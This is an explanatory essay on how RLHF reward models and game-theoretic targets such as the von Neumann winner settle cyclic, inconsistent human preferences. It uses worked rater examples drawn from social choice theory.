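# Whether game-theoretic alignment targets avoid the choice of how to repair inconsistent human preferences, or move it elsewhere

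## Inconsistent raters and the choice that any repair makes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual method for fitting a language model to what people want. People compare two answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind of answer they prefer. This assumes that the judgements rank the answers from worst to best, but a group's judgements may not form a ranking. Most raters may prefer answer A to answer B, most may prefer B to C, and most may prefer C to A, so every possible ranking contradicts a majority somewhere. Researchers have recently proposed training methods based on game theory that do not need a ranking. They disagree about whether these methods free the designer from choosing which majority to overrule, or only move that choice somewhere less visible.

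### Comparisons and the preference matrix

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces learning from comparisons to two groups that independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. In this method, a machine infers its goal from statements that one behaviour is better than another. The method was appealing because a numerical reward for a task such as helping in a household is hard to write down, and a machine may exploit loopholes in a badly written one, whereas most people can say which of two attempts they like better.

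For language models, developers first use the comparisons to fit a scalar reward model, a network that gives each answer a single number. They then adjust the policy, which is the model's probability distribution over answers to each prompt, so that it earns a high reward without straying far from the reference policy, the model as it stood before this stage. The reward model normally rests on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, the share of raters who prefer A to B should be

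exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Equal rewards predict an even split, and a wider gap predicts a more lopsided one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this reading of the data assumes raters are interchangeable observers of one underlying quality and their disagreements are noise. If raters disagree because they want different things, fitting the reward also settles their dispute.

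A preference matrix holds the same information without any such formula. For every pair of answers, it gives the share of raters who prefer the first to the second. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) read each entry as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first answer to the second. The margin of A over B is the share preferring A minus the share preferring B.

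Suppose that 100 raters each rank three answers to one prompt:

| Raters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 30 | A, B, C |
| 25 | B, C, A |
| 30 | C, A, B |
| 15 | B, A, C |

Counting how many of them place one answer above another gives the preference matrix, in per cent:

| | preferred to A | preferred to B | preferred to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 60 | 45 |
| **B** | 40 | – | 70 |
| **C** | 55 | 30 | – |

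A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 70 to 30, and C beats A by 55 to 45, with margins of 20, 40 and 10 points. These preferences form a cycle. Each answer loses to another, so no ranking fits all three comparisons, and no answer is a Condorcet winner (one that a majority prefers to each of the others in pairwise comparisons).

No set of rewards reproduces these majorities, since r(A) would have to exceed r(B), r(B) exceed r(C), and r(C) exceed r(A). Under the Bradley–Terry formula, odds multiply along a chain, so odds of 3 to 2 for A over B and 7 to 3 for B over C imply odds of 7 to 2 for A over C. That would mean 78 per cent of raters prefer A to C, but only 45 per cent do. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, where majorities are never tied, a reward model can represent them if and only if they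 contain no cycle.

### Two sources of cycles

A single person's preferences can form a cycle. Someone may prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity, and C to A for its tact. Psychologists have long argued over how often people really do this.

Pooling can produce cycles even when every person is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described the effect in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the textbook case, in which three equal groups rank the options x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. Each option then loses to another by two thirds to one third. The 100 raters above are also individually consistent and produce the same kind of cycle, but their groups are unequal in size. The cycle arises because each majority is a different combination of groups. Raters who rank A, B, C or C, A, B prefer A to B, while those who rank B, C, A or C, A,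 B prefer C to A.

Arithmetic can sometimes distinguish the two sources. A consistent rater can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so the three majority shares cannot total more than 200 per cent unless somebody has given cyclic answers. In the example they total 185, which is possible with or without cyclic answers. The same matrix would come from a different hundred people: 55 who say that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, 30 who say the reverse, 10 who rank B, A, C and 5 who rank A, B, C. In that population 85 raters contradict themselves. A designer who has only the matrix cannot distinguish it from a population in which nobody does, and the raw data don't help either if each rater judged only one pair.

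When one person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, one of those answers was arguably a mistake, and the designer can ask again. When people are each consistent but disagree with one another, there may be no mistake to find, and whoever imposes a single ranking sides with some of them against others.

In theory, pooled cycles should be common when there are many answers. Liu and colleagues assumed that raters draw their rankings at random from a distribution that may favour some rankings over others. With three or more raters, the probability of at least one cycle then approaches one exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. A cycle may be harmless if it involves only bad answers, so their result on Condorcet winners is more relevant to training. The probability that such a winner exists falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of answers with three raters, and roughly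 as one over the number of answers with a large panel. These theorems assume random raters, and real raters agree about a good deal. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) cites earlier studies to claim that both pooled human judgements and AI judges are "routinely intransitive" in practice.

### What a ranking must overrule

Three answers can be ranked in six ways. Each ranking overrules at least one majority in the example, and three overrule two. The last column shows how many of the raters' 300 individual judgements each ranking contradicts.

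| Ranking | Majorities overruled | Judgements contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C over A | 125 |
| B, C, A | A over B | 135 |
| B, A, C | A over B; C over A | 145 |
| C, A, B | B over C | 155 |
| A, C, B | B over C; C over A | 165 |
| C, B, A | A over B; B over C | 175 |

With only two answers, the designer would have little to decide. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule that accepts every pattern of votes, treats all voters equally, treats both options equally and always responds to a changed vote in the right direction. With a third answer, majorities can conflict, and then something other than a majority has to decide between them.

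There are respectable arguments for each of the three answers. For three candidates, Condorcet proposed setting aside the smallest majority. Here that removes C's victory over A, puts A first, and gives the ranking that contradicts the fewest judgements. Someone who cares more about first choices will prefer B, which 40 raters ranked first, compared with 30 each for A and C. If C is the cautious answer to a risky question, a designer might keep it unless three quarters of raters favour a particular replacement, a level of support that neither A nor B reaches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a rule treats the options unequally, which can be justified when there is a presumption in favour of one of them, such as the presumption of innocence in a jury trial.

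A designer can treat the votes as evidence of which answer is best, assuming that a best answer exists and that raters sometimes misjudge it. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, examined this idea and found that it does not lead to a single rule. Condorcet's method finds the most likely ranking, but the rival method of Jean-Charles de Borda, which scores each answer by its average share of wins, sometimes gives a better estimate of the best single answer. The two methods disagree in the example, where Condorcet's puts A first and Borda's puts B first. The designer still has to decide whether the raters were trying to find a fact at all and, if so, whether to estimate the ranking or the best single answer.

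The preference matrix also omits some of the evidence in the raters' full rankings. Suppose that among another hundred raters, 30 rank A > B > C, 15 rank A > C > B, 40 rank B > C > A and 15 rank C > A > B. Their matrix is identical to the one above, but A now has the most first places, with 45 to B's 40. The matrix therefore doesn't contain enough information to apply a rule that counts first places, so training on the matrix alone already excludes that rule.

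### Whether a game avoids the choice

Defenders of game-theoretic training argue that the problem comes from requiring a ranking. They aim instead for the von Neumann winner, a lottery over answers that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other lottery. Such a lottery always exists, even when preferences form a cycle. If one answer beats all the others, the lottery gives that answer probability 1. In a cycle like the one above, it gives A, B and C each some probability. Training a model towards this lottery is called Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), after the proposal by Munos and colleagues, and usually involves having the model compete against its own outputs. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) lists four other methods that treat alignment as a similar kind of game.

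Part of the case for this target is a criticism of reward models. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that when preferences form a cycle, noise in the training data decides how a reward model breaks the tie, so the outcome is "entirely arbitrary". This criticism fits near-ties best. With plenty of evenly spread comparisons from the 100 raters, a reward model would settle on B every time. That result is systematic, so it needs a different criticism.

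Munos and colleagues also argue from stability. They imagine three kinds of people and three possible answers. Each kind firmly prefers one answer to one other and has no other preferences, and their pooled views form a cycle. A model that maximises reward always gives one answer when one kind is slightly rarer than the other two, and always gives a different answer when that kind is slightly more common, whereas the lottery's probabilities shift only a little. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, accordingly describe the lottery as a principled way to handle such data. Their example is an even cycle among three people and three colours, where giving each colour an equal chance is hard to fault. An uneven cycle is harder because the sizes of the majorities, the first choices and any presumption in favour of one answer can all support different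 answers.

Halpern and colleagues give the most careful version of the defence, which is that any target consisting of one answer must break the cycle somewhere, while a lottery can leave the disagreement unresolved. This claim is correct, because the lottery does not rank A above C or C above A.

Critics answer that somebody still had to set up the lottery. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that anyone who wants an AI to follow society's views must first decide whose views count, how to find them out and how to combine them. The designer cannot leave these questions to the machine, because the machine would need a procedure for answering them, which the designer would have to supply. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, conclude that combining people's preferences "merely relocates" the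 moral choice. Both works concern aggregation in general and neither examines the von Neumann winner, so they give reason to suspect that it also relocates the choice but do not show that it does.

A more direct criticism comes from within the game-theoretic literature. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that the points in the game need not equal the raw shares of raters, and studies what happens under other scoring. Any scoring that makes a loss worth less than a tie, and a win worth at least as much as a tie, still selects a Condorcet winner whenever one exists, so the designer's choice among such scorings makes no difference in that case. In a cycle there is no such winner, and the guarantee doesn't cover how much weight each answer receives. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026), which develops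 a method in this family, credits the approach with robustness to cycles but grants that its objective has limitations.

### A test for hidden choices

The dispute is about the settings that a designer must fix before there is a game to solve. The designer chooses the electorate (the people whose comparisons count, and the weight each receives) and how to treat raters who see no difference between two answers. In practice, someone must train a preference model to stand in for the raters by predicting what share of them prefer the first of two answers. The designer also chooses the comparison set (the answers or policies allowed to compete), the payoff function (which converts shares of raters into points), and the reference policy, along with how strongly the new model is pulled toward it.

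A setting is a hidden choice if two defensible values for it give different results from the same people. A value is defensible if someone could give a reason for it without mentioning which answer it helps. For example, a designer could defend weighting raters to match the national population, but not ignoring a rater because he dislikes A. A setting that every reasonable designer would fix in the same way is not a hidden choice, even if the result depends heavily on it.

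A hidden choice is value-laden if its effect favours some people or some considerations over others. A choice between two rules can do this even if both rules treat all raters alike and all answers alike, as setting aside the smallest majority and counting first places do. For the same 100 people, one of these rules gives A and the other gives B, so the 40 raters who put B first have good reason to care which rule the designer picked.

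RLHF with a scalar reward model also depends on a pool of raters, a set of competing answers and a reference policy. Where a setting affects both methods in the same way, its influence is no argument for going back to rankings, but it does count against any claim that the game takes the raters as they are. The critics' stronger claim, that the game reintroduces the choice it was meant to avoid, holds only if some settings change how the lottery divides probability among the answers in a cycle.

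## How a scalar reward settles a cycle: an implicit Borda count

No set of rewards can reproduce the preferences of the 100 raters, but a reward model trained on them will still assign rewards. Training finds the rewards that fit the data most closely, and its measure of fit acts as a voting rule. With enough evenly spread data, that rule is the Borda count, which ranks options by their average share of wins. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that this happens even when designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's preferences.

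### The loss and its minimum

Write σ(t) for 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at t = 0. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the predicted share of raters who prefer answer y to answer z is σ(r(y) − r(z)). Each time a rater prefers y to z, that comparison contributes a loss of

log(1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

This loss is close to zero when y has a much higher reward than z. It is 0.69 when the rewards are equal, and it grows roughly in proportion to the gap when z has the higher reward. Training adjusts the rewards to minimize the total loss, which is the same as choosing the rewards that make the observed judgements most probable.

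Suppose that the developer has unlimited comparisons, that every pair of answers comes up equally often, and that the model can give each answer any reward, independently of the rest. Let P(y, z) be the actual share of raters who prefer y to z. The average loss on that pair is

−P(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) − (1 − P(y, z)) log σ(r(z) − r(y)).

If r(y) rises slightly, this loss changes at the rate σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z), the predicted share minus the actual one. At the minimum no small change in r(y) can reduce the total loss, so these differences add up to zero over all the answers z that y meets:

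Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y, z).

The fitted model may get every single comparison wrong, but each answer's predicted win shares have the same total as its actual ones.

If y has a higher reward than w, the model predicts a larger share for y than for w against every third answer, and more than half for y against w. So y has the larger predicted total. Since the predicted and actual totals are equal, y also has the larger actual total. If y and w have equal rewards, their totals are equal. The rewards therefore rank the answers by total win share, which is also the order of their Borda scores.

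The loss may have no finite minimum. If everyone prefers one answer to all the others, raising its reward always reduces the loss further. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds a small penalty on large rewards, which guarantees a single solution and leaves the order of the answers unchanged.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equality of totals to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it and, like Zermelo, assumed that the formula was true of the data. Anderson and colleagues published the version closest to the one above in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues restated it for human feedback. They call a rater's identity "hidden context" because it affects the judgements but the reward model never receives it. The model therefore has to average over it, and the theorem shows which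 average results.

### The 100 raters under equal sampling

If all pairs are sampled equally often, A's win shares total 0.60 + 0.45 = 1.05, B's total 0.40 + 0.70 = 1.10, and C's total 0.55 + 0.30 = 0.85. The fitted rewards are about 0.13 for B, 0.07 for A and −0.20 for C. The reward model ranks B first, although 60 of the 100 raters prefer A to B. How far the policy moves towards B depends on how strongly training keeps it close to the reference policy.

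| Comparison | Raters, per cent | Fitted model, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60 | 48 |
| B over C | 70 | 58 |
| C over A | 55 | 43 |

All three predictions are too low by the same 12 points because each answer's errors must cancel. If the model underestimates how often A beats B, it must overestimate how often A beats C by the same amount. That means it also underestimates how often C beats A by that amount, and the same reasoning applies to the rest of the cycle.

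A quite different electorate would produce the same rewards, apart from rounding. Suppose that 52 per cent preferred B to A, 58 per cent preferred B to C and 57 per cent preferred A to C. There would be no cycle, and B would be the Condorcet winner. Nobody could tell from the rewards alone whether B had beaten A or lost to it by 20 points.

### How sampling sets the weights

B leads because it beats C by 70 to 30, while A loses to C by 45 to 55. This difference outweighs A's direct victory over B. The result therefore depends on how often C appears in the comparisons.

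Developers usually get answers to compare by sampling them from a language model, which may phrase the same answer in several ways. Suppose the sample contains A, B, C and a paraphrase of A that every rater considers exactly as good as A. Counting a tie as half a win, the totals are:

| Answer | Against A | Against the copy of A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 1.55 |
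| **Copy of A** | 0.50 | – | 0.60 | 0.45 | 1.55 |
| **B** | 0.40 | 0.40 | – | 0.70 | 1.50 |
| **C** | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 | – | 1.40 |

A overtakes B, even though no rater has changed their opinion. But copying an answer does not always help it. If the sample contained a second copy of B instead, A would still come first, with 1.65 to B's 1.60, because A beats B and would face it twice.

If both answers in each comparison are drawn independently from the same source, the reward model ranks answers by their average share of wins against a random draw, counting a comparison of an answer with itself as a tie. For these 100 raters, A comes first if C's share of the draws is below 2/7 and B's is above 1/7. B comes first if C's share is above 2/7 and A's is below 4/7. C comes first if A's share is above 4/7 and B's is below 1/7. All three tie if the shares of A, B and C are exactly 4/7, 1/7 and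 2/7. Even with perfect data from the same people, whoever collects the comparisons can make any of the three answers come first by changing how often each is drawn.

The collector has more influence still if some pairs are never compared. If raters compare only A with B and B with C, the formula fits the data perfectly and ranks the answers A, B, C. Leaving out only the pair A and B gives B, C, A, and leaving out only B and C gives C, A, B. Each time, the reward model ranks the missing pair against the majority's preference, and the loss shows no misfit. The ranking also no longer has to follow average win shares. When A and B are never compared, C ranks above A even though A wins a larger average share of its comparisons, 45 per cent to C's 42.5.

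A designer could reasonably keep paraphrases as separate answers, because the sample then reflects what the model writes, or merge them, because people were judging the substance. The choice determines whether A or B comes first, so it meets the test for a hidden choice, and it affects the 40 raters who prefer B to A.

Halpern and colleagues describe a repair that Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proposed in 2025. It treats answers as points in a space and weights each one by the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer. Two near-identical answers then split a single region, so adding a paraphrase barely changes the rewards. Someone still has to choose the space and the measure of distance, and in the example those choices would determine whether C's region was larger or smaller than 2/7. The von Neumann winner needs no such repair for exact copies, though near-copies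 can change it.

### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

Swamy and colleagues instead describe training a reward model as "akin to computing Copeland Winners". Copeland's rule picks the answer that wins the most majority contests. For the 100 raters, Borda's rule puts B first, while Copeland's gives a three-way tie because each answer wins one contest and loses one.

The discrepancy comes from their example, in which every preference is either unanimous or evenly split. They score a unanimous win as 1, a unanimous loss as −1 and an even split as 0, then add up each answer's scores. Each sum is then wins minus losses, so Borda and Copeland give the same ranking. When preference shares can also fall between unanimous and even, the same sum adds up margins and gives Borda's ranking. The margins here total +20 points for B, +10 for A and −30 for C.

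Swamy and colleagues' charge of arbitrariness is correct for one common practice. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects take a majority vote on each pair and discard the size of the majority before fitting the rewards. The fitted rewards then follow Copeland's rule. For the 100 raters, all three rewards would be equal, and the smallest imbalance in the data would decide the winner.

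Majority labels can also reverse the effect of the duplicate. With two copies of A in the sample, C wins two contests, each copy of A wins one and ties one, and B wins one. The reward model therefore puts C first, whereas graded shares put A first. A designer who believes that each pair has one correct answer can defend majority labels as a way to remove noise. But if the raters want different things, majority labels erase the difference between a majority of 55 and a majority of 70.

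### When the model cannot score answers freely

The Borda theorem assumes that the model can set each answer's reward separately. A real reward model computes rewards from features of the text, so changing one reward changes others. The resulting ranking can violate unanimity, placing answer w above answer y even though every rater prefers y. Borda's rule cannot do this when each rater's preferences are consistent, because anyone who prefers w to some third answer also prefers y to it. So y does at least as well as w against every other answer, and it also beats w.

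In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. They proved that minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss, or any of a broad family of similar losses, can give the lower reward to an answer that every rater prefers. It can also contradict the majorities even when they form a consistent ranking that the model could represent. Earlier work had found conflicts with majorities when some pairs were compared more often than others, but Ge and colleagues found them even when every pair was compared equally often.

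Their counterexample uses two features and two groups of raters. The larger group values both features equally, while the smaller group wants as little as possible of the first and ignores the second. Answers X, Y and Z have feature values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), so the larger group ranks them X, Y, Z and the smaller group ranks them Z, Y, X. The loss is lowest when the three rewards are evenly spaced, and the only weighted sum that achieves this uses only the first feature. The example also includes a near-copy of each answer, which hardly changes the best fit. Z's copy has slightly less of the first feature and somewhat more of the second. Both groups prefer this copy to Z, but the reward model scores it lower because the large disagreements over X, Y and Z determine the weights, and the small difference on which everyone agrees has almost no influence.

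Training on majority labels does not solve the problem. Ge and colleagues found that it can guarantee agreement with the majorities whenever they form a ranking that the model can represent. They also found that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, no method using only the direction of each majority can guarantee that unanimous preferences are respected. They designed a rule that provides both guarantees, but it searches over rankings instead of minimising a loss, which is the usual training method.

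Unanimity may be rare among raters, but *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) suggests that it is more likely when the voters are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A violation then means that an answer gets a higher reward than another answer that is better on every principle. The paper also proves that more flexible reward models can still fail this way, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width and bounded parameters. The proofs construct the set of answers after fixing the model's size, and larger models require more answers, so the theorems do not establish how often a large reward model would make this mistake on ordinary text.

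Better data can restore unanimity in an idealised case. In a weighted-sum model, each comparison is an arrow in feature space from one answer to the other. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the fitted rewards respect unanimity if the arrows cover all directions evenly, the arrows have equal length, and at least two voters differ. The rewards can still overrule majorities. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is always a fault, because strict agreement with majorities would make the reward model switch completely from one group's view to another's when the first group's share fell just below half. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) takes a more practical approach, with an algorithm that violates unanimity and majority preferences less often than the weighted-sum Bradley–Terry model does, including on data with cycles.

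### Whether Borda's rule is a good one

The usual argument for Borda's rule is that it favours broadly acceptable answers. An answer can score well by doing fairly well against many others, even if it loses one direct comparison. Halpern and colleagues describe the winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to, and note the standard complaint that the rule rewards blandness. But the rule only tends to pick such compromises. Of the 100 raters, 30 rank B last and only 25 rank A last, so A is less objectionable, yet B wins because 40 raters rank it first.

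Critics object that the Borda count can overrule a majority. Maura-Rivero and colleagues imagine five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. With two points for a first place and one for a second, red gets 7, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins, although three of the five like blue best. If green were not an option, blue would win.

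In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin (2024) defends the rule with almost the same example. In his version, 45 per cent of voters rank x first, then z, then y, while 55 per cent rank y first, then x, then z. Borda's rule chooses x, although a majority prefers y. If the first group moves z to the bottom, the rule chooses y, even though nobody has changed how they rank x and y. This violates the economist Kenneth Arrow's independence condition, which requires the collective choice between two options to depend only on how people rank those two.

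Maskin argues that the condition is too strict because z's position carries information. If an observer knows nothing in advance that distinguishes the three options, a voter who ranks z between x and y probably sees a larger gap between them than a voter who ranks z below both, because the first voter's gap runs from best to worst. He therefore proposes a weaker condition, which also lets the collective choice depend on how many options each voter places between x and y. Borda's rule is the only rule that satisfies this condition together with several standard requirements, such as treating all voters and all options equally. His proof assumes a continuum of voters, and *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite electorates.

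This is why B wins among the 100 raters. None of the 60 who prefer A to B place C between them, but 25 of the 40 who prefer B to A do. Weighting each rater's preference by how many places apart they rank A and B gives 60 for A and 25 × 2 + 15 = 65 for B. On Maskin's reading, the reward model ranks B above A because the minority who prefer B care more about the choice than the majority who prefer A.

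Paraphrases weaken this reading. Adding the copy of A increases the average distance between B and the two versions of A by half a place for every rater. The count becomes 90 for A and 85 for B, so A wins simply because more raters rank it above B than below. The extra half-place is not evidence of how strongly anyone feels. Maskin's assumption is reasonable for a rule adopted before anyone knows the options, but hard to defend once the designer can see that two of them are the same answer reworded.

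Raters can also exaggerate the strength of their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that, under Borda's rule, people may gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose that six of the 30 raters who rank the answers in the order A, B, C claim to prefer C to B. The majority preference in each of the three pairs stays the same, but B's total falls from 1.10 to 1.04, and their first choice, A, wins with 1.05.

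The objection that the rule overrules majorities is strongest when one answer beats all the others, as blue does in the colour example, because the rule could have chosen that answer without overruling any majority that preferred another. In a cycle, every answer loses to some other, so the objection can only be to which defeat the rule ignores. The reward model chooses B and ignores a defeat by 60 to 40, whereas Condorcet's method chooses A and ignores one by only 55 to 45.

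## How the von Neumann winner settles a cycle

The von Neumann winner mixes the answers at random, so nobody has to choose which defeat to ignore. The probabilities depend only on the sizes of the majorities. For the 100 raters, A gets 4/7, C gets 2/7, and B, the reward model's top answer, gets only 1/7.

### A game between two lotteries

In a hypothetical game, a proposer and a challenger each submit a lottery over the answers. A referee draws one answer from each lottery and shows the pair to a random rater. The player whose answer the rater prefers wins. If both draws produce the same answer, a coin toss decides the winner.

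Let π(y) be the probability that the proposer's lottery gives to answer y, and π′(z) the probability that the challenger's lottery gives to answer z. As before, P(y, z) is the share of raters who prefer y to z, and P(y, y) is one half. The proposer's chance of winning is

P(π ≻ π′) = Σ π(y) π′(z) P(y, z),

where the sum runs over every pair of answers. A cautious proposer assumes that the challenger will find the most damaging reply, and therefore solves

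max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

The inner minimum is the proposer's chance of winning against the best reply to a given lottery. The outer maximum is the highest such chance across all lotteries, and any lottery that achieves it is a von Neumann winner.

If the players could submit only single answers, whoever committed first would be at a disadvantage. If the proposer committed first, the challenger would reply to A with C, to B with A and to C with B, so the proposer would win 45, 40 or 30 per cent of the time, respectively. The proposer's best choice would be A, which guarantees 45 per cent. If the challenger committed first, the proposer could win at least 55 per cent of the time.

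John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this gap disappears when both players may use lotteries. Suppose v is the highest winning chance that a proposer who commits first can guarantee. The players have the same options, so a challenger who commits first can also guarantee v, which leaves the proposer with 1 − v. The order makes no difference under von Neumann's theorem, so v = 1 − v, which makes v one half. Every preference matrix therefore has a lottery that no rival beats on average. The theorem covers language models if their answers have a maximum length, because the number of possible answers is then finite. If a model can treat each prompt separately, each prompt is a separate game.

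### From voting theory to language models

Germain Kreweras published the idea in 1965 as a way to choose among candidates when majorities form a cycle. Peter Fishburn proposed it independently in 1984 and studied it in more detail. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, recount how economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists later rediscovered it or close variants. The variants score the game differently. Kreweras, for example, counted only which candidate won each majority contest, not the margin.

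Few people would want a lottery to choose a president. Brandl and colleagues thought the method better suited to decisions a group makes repeatedly, such as which song an internet radio station should play next. A language model also makes repeated choices, since it may answer the same question for many people.

The lottery reached machine learning through research on search engines. A search engine can show a user a mixture of two rankings of web pages and infer from the clicks which ranking the user prefers. Most earlier algorithms for learning from such comparisons assumed that one option beats all the others. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) dropped that assumption in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*. They looked for a randomised policy that beats or ties with every other policy, and named it the von Neumann winner.

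Munos and colleagues made this the target for training language models. Swamy and colleagues developed a self-play method for the same target and tested it on simulated robots and small games. In *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024), Wu, Sun and colleagues adapted self-play to language models with seven and eight billion parameters. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the approach to models that generate images.

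### Training by self-play

With a small table of answers, a computer can find the lottery by linear programming, a standard way to optimise under linear constraints. A language model can write far too many answers for a table, so developers approach the lottery step by step. One common procedure is a loop:

1. The current model writes several answers to a prompt.
2. A judge, usually a preference model, compares the answers in pairs.
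3. Each answer receives its win rate against the others as a reward.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes answers with high win rates more likely.
5. The updated model writes new answers, and the loop starts again.

In an idealised version, the probability of answer y in the next round is

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) · exp(η · wₜ(y)),

where wₜ(y) is the win rate of y against the current model's answers and η sets the size of the step. The game has two players, but Swamy and colleagues proved that training needs only one model. The game is symmetric, so two copies that started out identical and followed the same update rule would stay identical, and the second copy would add nothing.

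The rewards change as the model changes. Suppose a model starts with equal probabilities for A, B and C. Against answers drawn from this model, B wins 53.3 per cent of the time, A 51.7 per cent and C 45 per cent. This is the Borda order, so the first update favours B, as a reward model would. But as C becomes rarer, B less often meets the opponent it beats by the widest margin, and A, which beats B, overtakes it. C then recovers because it beats A.

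The rewards stop changing the model when every answer wins exactly half the time against the current mixture. That happens when the mixture is 4/7 A, 1/7 B and 2/7 C. These are also the sampling shares at which a reward model gives all three answers the same reward. A reward model compares answers with a fixed sample, whereas self-play keeps changing the sample until every answer wins half the time against it.

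With small steps, the model in this example would keep circling that mixture without settling on it. Swamy and colleagues proved that the average of the models from all rounds comes as close to a von Neumann winner as desired if training runs long enough. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot with cyclic preferences about where it should stop. Each stopping place lost to places in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, so no direction was best. During training, the robot's stopping places traced full circles. Because the variety came from many successive versions of the robot's policy, a developer who released only the last version could lose much of that variety.

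Munos and colleagues avoid averaging by making the model compete against a blend of itself and the starting model. They proved that the last model in the sequence converges in an idealised setting, but to the solution of a game that also rewards staying close to the starting model.

### The rule for a three-answer cycle

For three answers in a cycle, the solution has a simple formula. Let a be the margin of A over B, b the margin of B over C, and c the margin of C over A, all greater than zero. If a lottery gives the answers probabilities p(A), p(B) and p(C), its average margins are

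- against A: c · p(C) − a · p(B)
- against B: a · p(A) − b · p(C)
- against C: b · p(B) − c · p(A)

A von Neumann winner cannot have a negative margin against any answer, so it must give all three answers some probability. If p(A) were zero, the margin against B would be −b · p(C), so p(C) would also have to be zero. That would leave only B, which loses to A. The same reasoning applies to p(B) and p(C).

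None of the three margins can be positive either. Multiplying each margin by the probability of the answer it refers to and adding the results gives the lottery's margin against itself, which is zero. Since no term in that sum is negative, every term must be zero. Setting the three margins to zero gives

p(A) : p(B) : p(C) = b : c : a.

Each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. For the 100 raters, the margins a, b and c are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, which add up to 0.7.

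| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choices, per cent | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Borda score, per cent | 52.5 | 55 | 42.5 |
| Margin between the other two, points | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Probability in the lottery | 4/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 |

B has the most first choices and the highest Borda score but gets the lowest probability, half that of C, which has the lowest Borda score. An answer's probability depends on how much it is needed to keep other answers from beating the lottery. B beats C by a large margin, so it would beat any lottery that contains much C unless the lottery also contained enough A, which beats B. B's large margin over C therefore raises the probability of A. C beats A by only 10 points, so a small probability of B is enough to counter C.

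This can produce odd results when raters change their minds. Suppose that five of the 30 raters who rank the answers C, A, B switch to B, C, A. A's lead over B shrinks to 55 to 45, B's lead over C grows to 75 to 25, and C still beats A by 55 to 45. The new lottery gives A a probability of 5/7, and B and C 1/7 each. The five raters moved B from last place to first and A from second to last, yet B's probability has not changed and A's has risen by 1/7.

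The rule also accounts for the smooth shifts in the example from Munos and colleagues, where each of three groups cares about only one pair of answers. The margin in each pair is the share of people who care about it, so each answer's probability equals the share of people who have no opinion about that answer. If more people start to care only about X against Y, Z becomes more likely. Munos and colleagues consider the lottery better aligned with the diversity of human preferences than a single answer would be. This view is plausible when the three groups are about equal, since each answer then gets a probability of about a third. When the groups differ in size, the lottery still includes all three answers, but the probabilities do not measure how much support each one has.

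### What the lottery guarantees

The von Neumann winner never includes an answer from outside the Smith set, the smallest set of answers whose members each beat every answer outside it. Suppose a lottery gives some probability to answers outside the set. A challenger could copy the lottery but draw again whenever the result fell outside. The two would be even on average when the original drew an answer from inside the set, but the challenger would have the advantage when the original drew one from outside, so the original would lose overall. A lottery with all its probability outside the set would lose to any answer inside.

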